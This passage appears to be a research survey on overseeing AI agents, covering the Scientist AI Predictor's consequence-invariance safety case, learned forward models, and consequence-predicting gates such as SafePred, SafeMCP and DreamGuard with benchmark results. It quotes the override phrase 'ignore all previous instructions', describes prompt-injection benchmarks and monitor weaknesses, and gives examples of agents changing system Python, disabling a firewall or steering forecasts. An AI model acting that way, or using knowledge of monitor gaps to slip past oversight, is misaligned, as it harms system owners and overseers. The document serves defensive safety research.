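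Whether the migration is actually safe becomes a separate, hidden variable. The Predictor has to estimate this variable from how well it would explain all the records, including test results and what others said. An overseer can then ask whether the migration is safe, rather than what the agent would say about it. This is meant to let the Predictor learn from human text without imitating the people who wrote it. The conversion may also protect against hostile instructions, because "ignore all previous instructions" would enter the system only as a record that someone wrote it.

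Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion must achieve but do not yet provide an algorithm for it. They also assume that the Predictor will learn to explain claims by underlying facts, because one fact can account for what many sources say. They support this with informal arguments and propose tests, such as checking that the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases. The design also requires training the Predictor from scratch on the converted data, not starting from an existing language model.

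### Consequence invariance

A forecaster who can influence events may be able to make their forecast come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then deliberately plays badly for Brazil. Consequence invariance is meant to keep training from encouraging similar behaviour. Training may reward the Predictor for matching the posterior, but must never reward, penalise or select it for the effects its answers would have. The data stay fixed during training, and later events can enter only as ordinary records in a new training run's data. The Predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers.

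The formal definition uses shuffles of the future, which swap possible future events without changing the past or any prior probability. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. Suppose a number moves one step left or right at a time, and publishing any probability between 25% and 75% for a move to the right makes that probability correct. A Predictor could then steer the number towards +5 without ever giving a wrong probability. But left and right are mirror images here, so a Predictor that is itself invariant and favours a move to the right at +3 must equally favour a move to the left at −3. It therefore can't steer towards +5 from both sides.

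The protection is incomplete even in this example, because an invariant Predictor could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The definition also offers no protection where no suitable symmetry exists. Bengio and colleagues require invariance only of the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

### The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare

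Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. Their main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

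The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Nobody can calculate either one directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, serious harm requires a guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users of a mental health chatbot. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

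Bengio and colleagues present this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. However, a neural network's errors on similar questions often have a common cause, so a single blind spot could produce thousands of them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the relevant errors barely affect the training loss. They propose searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many, but it couldn't prove the claim.

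### Stated limits, evidence and criticism

The safety case covers only goals that arise within the Predictor. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, and the safety of agents that use the Predictor. It also measures danger by the ideal posterior, not by what would really happen. If theory C were true in the billing example, a perfectly honest Predictor would still output 5.2%, and this would not count as a failure under the theorem.

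Many software releases that are acceptable one at a time might add up to a serious risk, as in the bandit example, so someone has to check the total for each use. The analysis also treats withholding an answer as the safe option, but postponing a migration has risks too. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved the problem of getting a model to report the knowledge it contains, since some of that knowledge might be in a form that can't be expressed in words.

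LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This applies at most to training the Predictor. Using a guardrail still involves a trade-off between missing harms and blocking work, as the bandit experiment showed.

There is little evidence yet on whether the design works. The safety case contains no experiments, and LawZero has not yet reported a test of a trained Predictor. An experimental paper on LawZero's research page studies whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity, which is a separate question. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

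Critics doubt that a system this capable can have nothing like goals. In a comment on *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a post about an earlier paper on Scientist AI, Raymond D argues that a powerful hypothesis generator will probably form hypotheses about itself. The equivalent of persistent goals could then arise wherever its model of the world doesn't match reality, even if it has no hidden goals and makes no inaccurate predictions. The moving number example supports part of this objection, since a forecaster can steer the number while every forecast is correct. Consequence invariance removes one cause of steering, rewards for its results, but steering could still arise by accident. The safety case against accidental steering relies on C and R being small.

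*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the method would fall short in practice and in theory, and that even a successful Scientist AI would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agents. The safety case leaves out agents that people build around the Predictor, so it doesn't answer the second objection for such agents. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that people want agents and are building them, and said that in the short term the Predictor could improve the guardrails around them. That use depends less on whether Scientist AI can replace agents than on whether it estimates harm better than existing monitors do, which nobody has yet measured.

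## Whether causal structure improves learned forward models

An overseer who cannot write down rival theories can train a neural network as a forward model, which predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action in a given situation. The network learns from records that every agent produces as it works, which show each situation, the action taken and the situation that followed. Some researchers build causal structure into the network, with a separate mechanism for each variable and a graph linking the variables, while others leave it out.

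### From one step to several

Training adjusts the network until its predictions come close to the recorded next situations. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, describe a common version in which the network f predicts only the change:

ŝₜ₊₁ = sₜ + f(sₜ, aₜ)

For a database, the situation s might include the load and the number of waiting queries, and the action a might be "migrate". A rollout looks further ahead by feeding each prediction back into the model as the next starting point. From the second step on, each prediction therefore starts from a situation that is already slightly wrong.

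Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, and the system multiplies any existing error by at most L per step. After H steps the error is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε × (Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives nearly the same expression for the growth rate. If ε is 1% and L is 1.5, the error is at most 4.75% after three steps and 113% after ten. If L is 0.5, the error never exceeds 2%.

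Lambert and colleagues trained networks on simulated systems whose stability they could set. In stable systems, the prediction error soon levelled off. It rose quickly as the systems approached instability, and in unstable ones it grew too fast to plot. A database can behave in either way. When it has spare capacity, it clears a queue within minutes, so a small error in the predicted queue fades. When it is near its limit, users may resend delayed queries, and a small error can grow. Long rollouts are therefore likely to be least reliable for databases near their limit, which are the ones that most worry an overseer.

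Prediction errors do more harm when the model is used to choose actions, because a search through many candidates tends to pick those whose results the model predicts too optimistically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends short rollouts and comparing the predictions of several separately trained models. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), such measures help, but none fully prevents errors from accumulating.

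A model with a low average error can still be unsafe to act on. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a robot whose model loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path. It also notes that two situations can look identical for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

### One network or many mechanisms

An unstructured forward model is a single network that receives every variable and the action, and outputs every variable's next value. A structured one has a small network fᵢ for each variable i, which receives only that variable's causes:

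next value of i = fᵢ(current values of i's causes) + noise

If an action sets variable i, the chosen value replaces the output of fᵢ, as in any intervention. The action affects other variables only along the arrows of the graph, starting at the next step.

Madapathi points out that an unstructured network can also learn the correct effects of actions. It needs enough data and, like a conditional forecast, a record of every confounder. Structure should therefore help most when data is scarce or actions are combined in new ways. A mechanism with three inputs needs fewer examples than a network with twenty, and a structured model can replace two mechanisms at once even if the records only show one replaced at a time.

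*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the second advantage extends to entirely new combinations of situation and action, as long as each mechanism receives inputs of a kind it received in training. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) constructs a case in which that condition fails. Action 1 normally occurs exactly when a hidden condition holds, and action 2 normally occurs only after action 1. In one world, the outcome requires both actions, the hidden condition and some luck. In another, it requires all of these except action 1. Experiments that impose one action at a time cannot distinguish these worlds, because action 1 is always present when action 2 and the hidden condition occur together. But if someone imposes action 2 and prevents action 1, the outcome never happens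 in the first world and happens a quarter of the time in the second, assuming the hidden condition and the luck each have probability one half.

Kekić and colleagues prove that single-action experiments and ordinary records are enough if the actions' effects add up, each action has its own confounder, and the data cover the same range of actions. The effects of two database changes that compete for the same lock probably wouldn't add up.

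Hidden common causes also distort forward models. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, study agents that coordinate several software modules, such as payments and shipping. They prove that the error from a hidden common cause passes from module to module and may grow, shrink or cancel out along the way. More data of the same kind cannot remove this error.

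Their remedy keeps a separate mechanism for each module and adds an arrow between two modules after observing that an action in one produces a response in the other. If there are E true arrows, the number of trials per arrow that keeps the chance of missing any of them below δ is

N ≥ ln(E/δ) / (q × r)

Here q is the lowest probability that the action occurs in a trial, and r is the lowest probability that the test detects the response. With 20 arrows, δ = 5%, q = 10% and r = 50%, this comes to 120 trials. The theorem limits missed arrows but not false ones. A hidden cause that regularly prompts both a payment update and a shipment could produce a false arrow, unless the agent sometimes acts at random. Song and Cai report the clearest gains when an agent uses structured tools, whose dependencies directly determine which actions are valid.

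### A test in seven synthetic worlds

Madapathi used simulated worlds, where the true effect of every action is known, to test the two predictions about structure. Five worlds had 10 variables and two had 20, with randomly drawn arrows between variables. Each model trained on 10,000 steps. At about half of them, the simulator set one randomly chosen variable to a random value, and this randomization ruled out confounding.

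In each test episode, a planner received six candidate actions and used a forward model to simulate each one for three steps. It discarded any action predicted to push a safety variable past a threshold, then picked the remaining action with the best predicted result for a separate goal variable. If no action remained, it deferred. In a quarter of the episodes, every candidate was unsafe, so deferring was the right response. The safety variable was the one with the most direct and indirect causes, so the planner usually had to predict indirect effects.

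The structured model competed with three unstructured ones: a simple network, a recurrent network and a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. To make worlds of different difficulty comparable, Madapathi rescaled the rate of unsafe choices:

excess violations = (planner's rate − true model's rate) / (no-model rate − true model's rate)

A planner with the true model scores 0, and one that predicts that nothing will change scores 1. In one world, the planner with the true model chose unsafe actions in 3.7% of episodes, and the one that predicts no change did so in 37.7%. A planner with the structured model did so in 7.6%, which gives it a score of about 0.11.

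| Test | Structured model | Best rival | Paired runs in which the structured model was safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, one set at a time | 0.25 | 0.31 | 8 of 15 |
| 10 variables, two set at once | 0.18 | 0.28 | 13 of 15 |
| 20 variables, one set at a time | 0.41 | 0.53 | 4 of 6 |
| 20 variables, two set at once | 0.40 | 0.54 | 5 of 6 |

Training never included actions that set two variables at once, so these results support the prediction about new combinations. The difference in the first row is within the noise, as Madapathi acknowledges. The third row is also weak evidence, since it comes from two worlds and the structured model was safer than the rival in that row in only four of six runs. With 10 variables, the structured model reached the goal in 73% of episodes, and no planner could safely reach it in more than 75%, so its advantage didn't come from deferring more.

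The evidence on accuracy is stronger. The structured model had lower three-step prediction error in all 396 paired comparisons. It found every arrow in the 10-variable worlds and added no false ones. With 20 variables, it missed two to four of the 56 or 66 arrows.

The results gave less support to the prediction about small datasets. With 500 training steps, the structured model's prediction error was less than half that of any rival, but for single-variable actions its safety score was 0.31 against 0.32. For two-variable actions the scores were 0.29 and 0.48, about the same gap as with 10,000 steps. At 500 steps the model had not yet removed any arrows from its graph, so the graph could not explain the advantage, which came from the separate mechanisms and the correct treatment of actions.

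### Where structure failed or added little

Madapathi also trained a version that learns its own hidden variables, as many forward models do when their input is an image or a long log. It scored worse than all the other models, at 0.68 for 10 variables and 0.90 for 20. An action on the third observed variable changed the third hidden variable, but nothing in training made the two correspond. The model could still predict ordinary next steps, because the rest of the network compensated, but it mispredicted the later effects of new actions.

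Much of the other models' disadvantage came from how they handled actions, and Madapathi corrected this without retraining them. The correction predicts the next step as if no action had been taken, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and continues the rollout from there. With 10 variables, it improved the recurrent network's score from 0.49 to 0.38 and the Transformer's from 0.45 to 0.36. With 20 variables, it improved the score of every one of these models by 0.15 to 0.25. Their best results in the table already include this correction. An overseer who knows which settings a command changes can therefore get part of the benefit of causal structure without learning a causal graph.

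Other design choices mattered less. When the structured model had to learn that setting a variable to a value gives it that value, its score in the 10-variable worlds rose from 0.25 to 0.26. Training it to remove unnecessary arrows helped more, especially with 20 variables and two-variable actions, where the score rose from 0.40 to 0.53 without this training.

No planner came close to matching the true model. Even with the correct graph supplied, the structured model scored 0.24 for 10 variables and 0.34 for 20, so most of the remaining error came from something other than mistakes in the graph. The models learned their mechanisms from noisy measurements, and the planner treated each prediction as exact.

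### The withdrawn 36-fold claim

An earlier version of Madapathi's paper reported that causal structure cut safety violations from 18% for a Transformer to 0.5%. Madapathi has since withdrawn the claim.

First, the model had learned no causal structure. Its graph was empty in every run, so it differed from the true graph by all eight of the true graph's arrows. The first version presented this difference as a sign of precision.

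Second, the task didn't require foresight, because every candidate action set the safety or goal variable directly and a model only had to reproduce the value it was given. The unsafe values, from 1.6 to 2.5, were also outside the training range of −1.5 to 1.5, and the Transformer failed to extrapolate to them. When Madapathi moved the thresholds so that all the values fell inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate dropped from 15.6% to 2.0%. The other two competing models had no violations even in the original task once Madapathi checked their predictions of the observed variables instead of the hidden ones.

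### Outside the synthetic worlds

Madapathi's worlds suit the structured model unusually well because they have the same form, with effects that arrive one step later and added noise. The planner observes every variable, with some measurement noise, and knows which variables each action sets. The results therefore can't show whether structure helps when a log omits load, when a command has unknown targets, or when the relevant variables have to be extracted from text.

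Nam and colleagues tested forward models in simulated robotics, training them on records of experts at work. In one task, the experts pushed a block to a target, but the test required movement that avoided the block. Every position and movement was familiar, but many combinations were not, and the models did badly. Supplying the true positions of all objects solved the problem for planning free movement, but not for tasks that involve contact between objects, where prediction errors often rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

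Expert records can also teach a model to ignore the action. When Nam and colleagues replaced recorded actions with others, the prediction changed less in situations where the experts had almost always acted the same way. Similarly, if engineers nearly always postpone migrations under heavy load, a forward model may learn what usually happens under heavy load and predict much the same for "migrate" and "postpone". An overseer can test for this by swapping the action and checking whether the forecast changes.

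None of the models in that study had one mechanism per variable, so the study shows that better generalisation is needed, but not that causal structure would provide it. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests a model that has no explicit causal graph and instead receives examples from the new world as part of its input. After training on single mechanisms, the model predicted 31.6% of outcomes correctly for new pairs of mechanisms, and 69.3% once it had 256 examples. Overall accuracy also improved in a test with an unfamiliar rule about gates, but this hid a decline in the cases a safety check is meant to catch. The model got worse at cases in which a gate should block movement, and often predicted motion straight through the gate.

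### Language models and questions about interventions

Many software agents prompt a language model to predict an action's effects instead of using a trained forward model, and some gates do the same. How far to trust the prediction depends partly on the kind of question.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared intervention and counterfactual questions about the same short programs. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input if the hidden number is below 5, and otherwise multiplies the two. If the input 2 gave the output 6, a counterfactual question is what the input 3 would have given. The hidden number must be 4, so the answer is 7. The intervention version states that the hidden number is 4. Reasoning models were nearly perfect on intervention questions about code, but their accuracy was 25% to 40% lower on counterfactual ones, mainly because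 they failed to work out the hidden number. This suggests that the models of 2025 were better suited to telling an overseer what a migration will do than to telling an auditor whether it caused an outage.

*InterveneBench* (2026) tests models on real studies, which are less tidy than programs, by asking them to choose a method for estimating a policy's effect. GPT-5.1 chose the right type of method for 57% of the 42 studies that compared changes over time between groups and 40% of the 15 that used instrumental variables.

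Building a complete causal model is harder still. In *ReplaySCM*, Batzoglou (2026) gave language models the results of interventions on small systems of yes-or-no variables and asked them for the rule that determines each variable. A program then checked their answers against new interventions. The best model, GPT-5.4, got everything right in 34% of cases when it was given the order of the variables and 29% when it wasn't. Two conventional search programs got 54% to 62%. GPT-5.4 usually found most of the causal links, but with the order hidden it found the exact set in only 28% of cases. The language models had to answer without tools, so the test doesn't show how well they would do if they could write and run such a search.

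*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that could run experiments and, in most set-ups, write code. When questions named the cause and the outcome to examine, nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of them correctly in their best set-up. In a harder test, a simulated production system had lost output, and the model had 15 experiments to find a fix among about 25 controls. Success required both a working fix and a correct explanation. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, while several other models never succeeded.

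Most attempts never tried a working fix, though models that did try one recommended it 95% of the time. Some models didn't test the right control on its own, and others found it but missed the right dose or a necessary second control. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. Judged only by whether the fix worked, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 53% of cases, compared with 51% for a simple script that ranked controls by their correlation with output and then tested them.

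An overseer will therefore probably get a better answer by asking a model how the outage risk differs between migrating and postponing than by asking it to find out what could go wrong. However, Chen and colleagues assigned each control's role at random, so general knowledge about how such systems work didn't reliably help. A language model judging a real migration can draw on what people have written about locks, queues and replicas, and these tests don't measure how much that improves its forecasts.

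## Blocking or revising actions on predicted consequences

A forecast prevents an outage only if it changes what the agent does. An overseer can give the forecast to the agent as advice, or use it in a gate that can block the action. Many guards check only whether an action looks dangerous when the agent proposes it, so they will probably miss a valid migration that causes an outage days later. In 2026 several research groups built gates that predict an action's consequences before it runs, and one group examined how much the predictions contribute.

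### How SafePred checks an action

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In its main example, an agent has to get a project's code running, and the instructions don't mention creating a separate Python environment. The agent changes the version of Python that the whole computer uses. The code now runs, and a guard that checks only this step would probably classify the change as a harmless upgrade. But package managers and other important services depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

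SafePred processes each candidate action in four steps:

1. Rules. Before the agent starts, a language model reads written safety policies, extracts the rules and merges duplicates. SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the task.
2. Prediction. A language model receives a description of the screen, the candidate action, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It describes how the screen will change, and then the longer-term outcome, such as an obstacle that will be hard to undo.
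3. Scoring. The same model lists the rules that these outcomes would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
4. Decision. If the score is no higher than a set threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation and advice, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts.

In one case, an agent was about to run a script that needed administrator rights. The model predicted that the agent would enter the placeholder "password", which could later turn up in logs or scripts. After receiving advice, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for a person to type the real password.

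SafePred makes its long-term forecast in a single prediction rather than simulating each step, because errors accumulate in long rollouts, as they do in learned forward models. The forecast mostly concerns the task at hand, so harm to an unrelated service counts only if a rule covers it. For the migration, someone would have to write a rule against breaking other services, and the model would need information about which services use the table. The score measures the severity of the broken rules, not the probability of harm, so an overseer can't set the threshold at a 10% risk, as they could with the harm bounds from rival theories.

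### What SafePred's tests cover

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP, with GPT-4o as the agent. OS-Harm consists of tasks in office programs, a code editor and other software. In WASP, the agent visits web pages that contain hostile instructions. The strongest competing method overall was HarmonyGuard, which also gives the agent feedback but evaluates only the current action.

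| Guard | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred's largest advantage over HarmonyGuard in completed tasks is 21.4 percentage points, on WASP. However, Chen and colleagues classify all the WASP attacks as short-term risks, so these results provide little evidence about delayed harm.

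Chen and colleagues class 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. Without a guard, the agent already followed the rules in 41 of these, which left little room for improvement. With SafePred, it followed them in all 44. The paper gives a completion rate of 35.0% for the long-term tasks, but this is the same as the rate for all 100 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives it. The results for the other 56 tasks imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guard. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test immediate violations and seldom represent harm that is delayed or builds up.

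Better detection probably explains only part of SafePred's advantage. SafePred correctly labelled recorded WASP steps as safe or unsafe 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard. SafePred's step-by-step advice seems to matter more for completing tasks than for following rules. Without it, the agent still followed the rules in all 44 long-term tasks but completed only seven.

The gate nearly doubled the tokens (the units of text a model processes) used per task, from about 133,000 to 248,000, and roughly tripled the time. A smaller model that learned from larger models' predictions raised rule-following on OS-Harm from 87% to 94% but completed only 23% of tasks. Its training examples came from the same benchmark, so it might do worse on other benchmarks.

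### Refusing the task or removing the tool

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for phone agents that ends the task instead of prompting the agent for a better action. The gate first checks the user's request. Then, before each action, a model predicts the next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. The model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people.

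SeerGuard's test used 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. Yu and colleagues combine the results in a score:

score = ω × (share of high-risk tasks refused) + (1 − ω) × (share of low-risk tasks completed)

The weight ω sets how much refusing high-risk tasks counts toward the score, relative to completing low-risk ones. For an agent based on GPT-5.1, SeerGuard raises the score from 0.573 to 0.679 when ω is 0.8, but lowers it from 0.703 to 0.668 when ω is 0.5. These scores imply that refusals of high-risk tasks rose from about 49% to 69%, while completion of low-risk tasks fell from about 92% to 65%. SeerGuard therefore improves the score only when ω is above about 0.57.

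Each SeerGuard check took about 1.7 seconds, but the average task time with another agent model fell slightly, from 3.49 minutes to 3.35, because the gate ended some tasks early.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) can limit an agent's options before it chooses an action. It runs on the server that supplies the agent's tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to software. It uses a model trained to predict the state after each tool call and classify that state as safe, unsafe or critical. A state is critical if nothing has gone wrong yet but at least one available tool could cause a disaster. SafeMCP removes such tools from the list for the next step, and blocks the current call only if it predicts an unsafe state.

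In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent with administrator access disables a firewall to keep its connection open. If the tool for doing this is missing from the list, the agent opens specific ports instead, so it can continue working without proposing a dangerous action and having it rejected. On the ToolEmu benchmark, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99 and lowered its utility score from 0.25 to 0.22. A rival guard that criticises the agent's actions reached 0.89 for safety, but utility dropped to 0.09. This comparison may favour SafeMCP because Wang and colleagues generated training data with tools from ToolEmu.

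Removing a tool to prevent harm also prevents its harmless uses. An agent that maintains databases, for example, needs the command that changes a table, and whether that command causes an outage depends on the table and the load.

### Training the forecast to serve the decision

SafePred's forecasts normally come from a general language model. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model specifically to forecast the rest of an agent's run and then judge whether the run is safe. In the paper's example, an agent has set up graphics software that relies on a certain version of a shared driver. The agent later plans to install a newer version for a model-training task, and this installation would break the graphics software. The forecasting model has to connect the two tasks to detect the conflict.

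The model is trained on about 75,000 examples from simulated runs. For each one, it reads the beginning of a run, writes a summary of what will follow, and uses that summary to judge the run. Half of the reward for a summary depends on how closely it matches what followed, and half on how often it leads to the right judgement. Xiong and colleagues found that both parts are necessary. When they rewarded only the match, the agent completed 35% of harmless tasks instead of 68%, and about twice as many attacks succeeded.

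They also tested whether the forecasts help when a decision is being made. The attack figures below are averages over three benchmarks, and the completion figures come from one of them.

| What the guard used | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The start of the run only | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| The start and its own forecast | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| The start and a summary of the true future | 5.2% | 68.0% |

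This is good evidence that the content of a forecast can improve a decision. The forecasts were much less useful early on. When the guard saw only the first quarter of each run, 28.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 17.5% when it saw half. On a benchmark of long planning tasks, 49.8% succeeded when it saw a quarter of the run and 7.5% when it saw all of it. An overseer who needs warning well before a harmful step would get less protection than in the headline results.

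*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes its forecasts with a small neural network rather than in words. The network summarises the run so far in a fixed-size set of numbers, which it updates after every step. It estimates whether the proposed action is itself hazardous and whether a hazard is approaching, and the guard then passes, holds or blocks the action. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 20 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

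Lin and colleagues set the thresholds from runs known to be safe. They record the highest risk score in each one, then choose a threshold that only a small share of these scores exceed. With 99 safe runs and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold would be the 95th lowest score. If new safe runs resemble the old ones, their false alarm rate will stay within the limit on average.

On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over many steps, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. The data used to train it and set its thresholds came from other runs in the same benchmark. When the same thresholds were used on another benchmark, AgentDojo, false alarms rose to 29.4%. An overseer would therefore have to reset the thresholds for each new kind of work.

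Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on SafetyDrift, where it flagged 44.4% of safe runs but only 37.0% of unsafe ones. They are a rival team, and judging by the percentages, their test probably used only 27 runs of each kind. Still, the contrast with SafePred's own results shows how much a gate's performance can depend on the benchmark.

### Optional advice compared with a binding gate

All these tests compare complete systems, so most cannot separate the value of the forecasts from the effect of being checked. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the steps between prediction and action separately, using three arrangements. In the first, the agent worked without outside forecasts. In the second, it could ask for a forecast but did not have to follow it. In the third, a gate modelled on SafePred checked actions and sent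 back those it rated too risky. The same language model normally acted as both agent and forecaster.

One environment has office-type workflows with limits on which tools, files and information an agent may use. The adherence score starts at 100 and falls with each violation, and the completion score includes partial credit for unfinished work. The other environment has simulated household tasks. Confirmed safe success is the percentage of all runs in which the agent completed the task and demonstrably met the safety conditions. Each cell below gives the results without forecasts, with optional advice and with the gate.

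| Agent model | Office: adherence | Office: completion | Household: confirmed safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

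In the office workflows, the gate raised adherence for all four agents but lowered completion for three. It used about 6.3 times as many tokens as working without forecasts. In the household tasks, the gate used about 3.2 times as many tokens. It raised confirmed safe success for Gemini but lowered it for the other three agents. Optional advice had no consistent effect in either environment.

Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast in the household tasks, so forecasts can't have caused the 5.5-point drop in its confirmed safe success when they were available. Zhao and colleagues also report three separate office results for Qwen without forecasts, ranging from 76.8 to 78.8. The gate's office gains for Qwen and GLM and Gemini's 12.6-point gain in the household tasks are well above this variation, but the small household losses for Qwen and GPT-5.6-Terra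 are not.

The pattern changed little with a different model as the forecaster. With Qwen as the agent and either Gemini or DeepSeek as the forecaster, the gate raised adherence by about three or four points, and optional advice lowered it by five or six.

### How good the forecasts were

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts separately by giving seven models the beginnings of recorded runs and asking whether the next action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. Many of the models had high overall accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions.

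A forecaster can have high accuracy while missing most risky actions. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a forecaster flags five, two of which are risky. It classifies those two and 87 of the 90 safe actions correctly, so its accuracy is 89%. But its recall, the share of risky actions it catches, is only 20%. A forecaster that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 90%.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether forecasters named at least one rule the agent actually broke. This matters for a gate that gives advice, because a warning about the wrong rule may lead the agent to fix the wrong thing. Giving forecasters the full task rules could improve both this measure and recall, even when it didn't produce the highest accuracy.

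Performance generally got worse as the horizon lengthened, and the longest horizon was only six actions. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action, although some results recovered later. Forecasting a later action is harder partly because the model must predict what the agent will choose to do in the meantime. The test also compares each forecast only with what actually happened, so a warning about a risk the agent narrowly avoided counts as a mistake.

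### Whether the content of a forecast matters

Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts that the gate used. With Qwen as the agent in the office workflows, they obtained these results:

| Information used by the gate | Adherence | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Normal risk judgement, unrelated text as the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
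| Inverted forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Inverted forecasts label safe actions as risky and risky actions as safe. The gate then blocks the actions it would normally allow, so the agent can do very little and breaks few rules. With Gemini, inverted forecasts produced a perfect adherence score of 100 but a completion score of 4.7. A gate can therefore score well on adherence just by keeping the agent from doing much.

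Obstruction probably explains some of the gain from normal forecasts too, but how much may depend on the agent. Qwen gained 8.3 points of adherence with the normal gate and lost only 1.2 points of completion. GLM gained 10.1 points and lost 8.4, so obstruction could explain more of its improvement.

The result with unrelated text is weaker evidence against forecasts than it looks, because the gate still used the original judgement about which actions were risky and only the explanation was useless. For Qwen, a proper explanation therefore seems to help the agent finish its work more than it helps with following the rules. For Gemini, removing, replacing or damaging the explanation lowered the scores for both.

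A sandbox is an isolated copy of a system where one can try an action without affecting the original. Replacing forecasts with the actual results of actions tried in a sandbox raised Gemini's adherence from 72.2 to 82.4, but made almost no difference for Qwen or GLM. All three agents still broke rules. Each trial covered only one action and the safety checks available at that moment, so it could not show what the agent would do next or what would happen later. Similarly, an overseer who tests a migration on a copy of the database could miss an outage that depends on next week's traffic.

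One household run shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. An agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecast still included the live strip but rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

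Optional forecasts sometimes just reassured agents. In one office run, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The forecaster put the risk at zero, and the agent submitted the report unchanged. The evaluation recorded a violation of a rule on access to related cases.

### Agents that don't consult a simulator

Optional forecasts can help only if the agent requests them. In Zhao and colleagues' study, agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of office runs and in at most 16% of household runs. After receiving a forecast in an office workflow, the agent usually changed its next proposal, but forecasts turned unsafe actions into safe ones at most 20% of the time.

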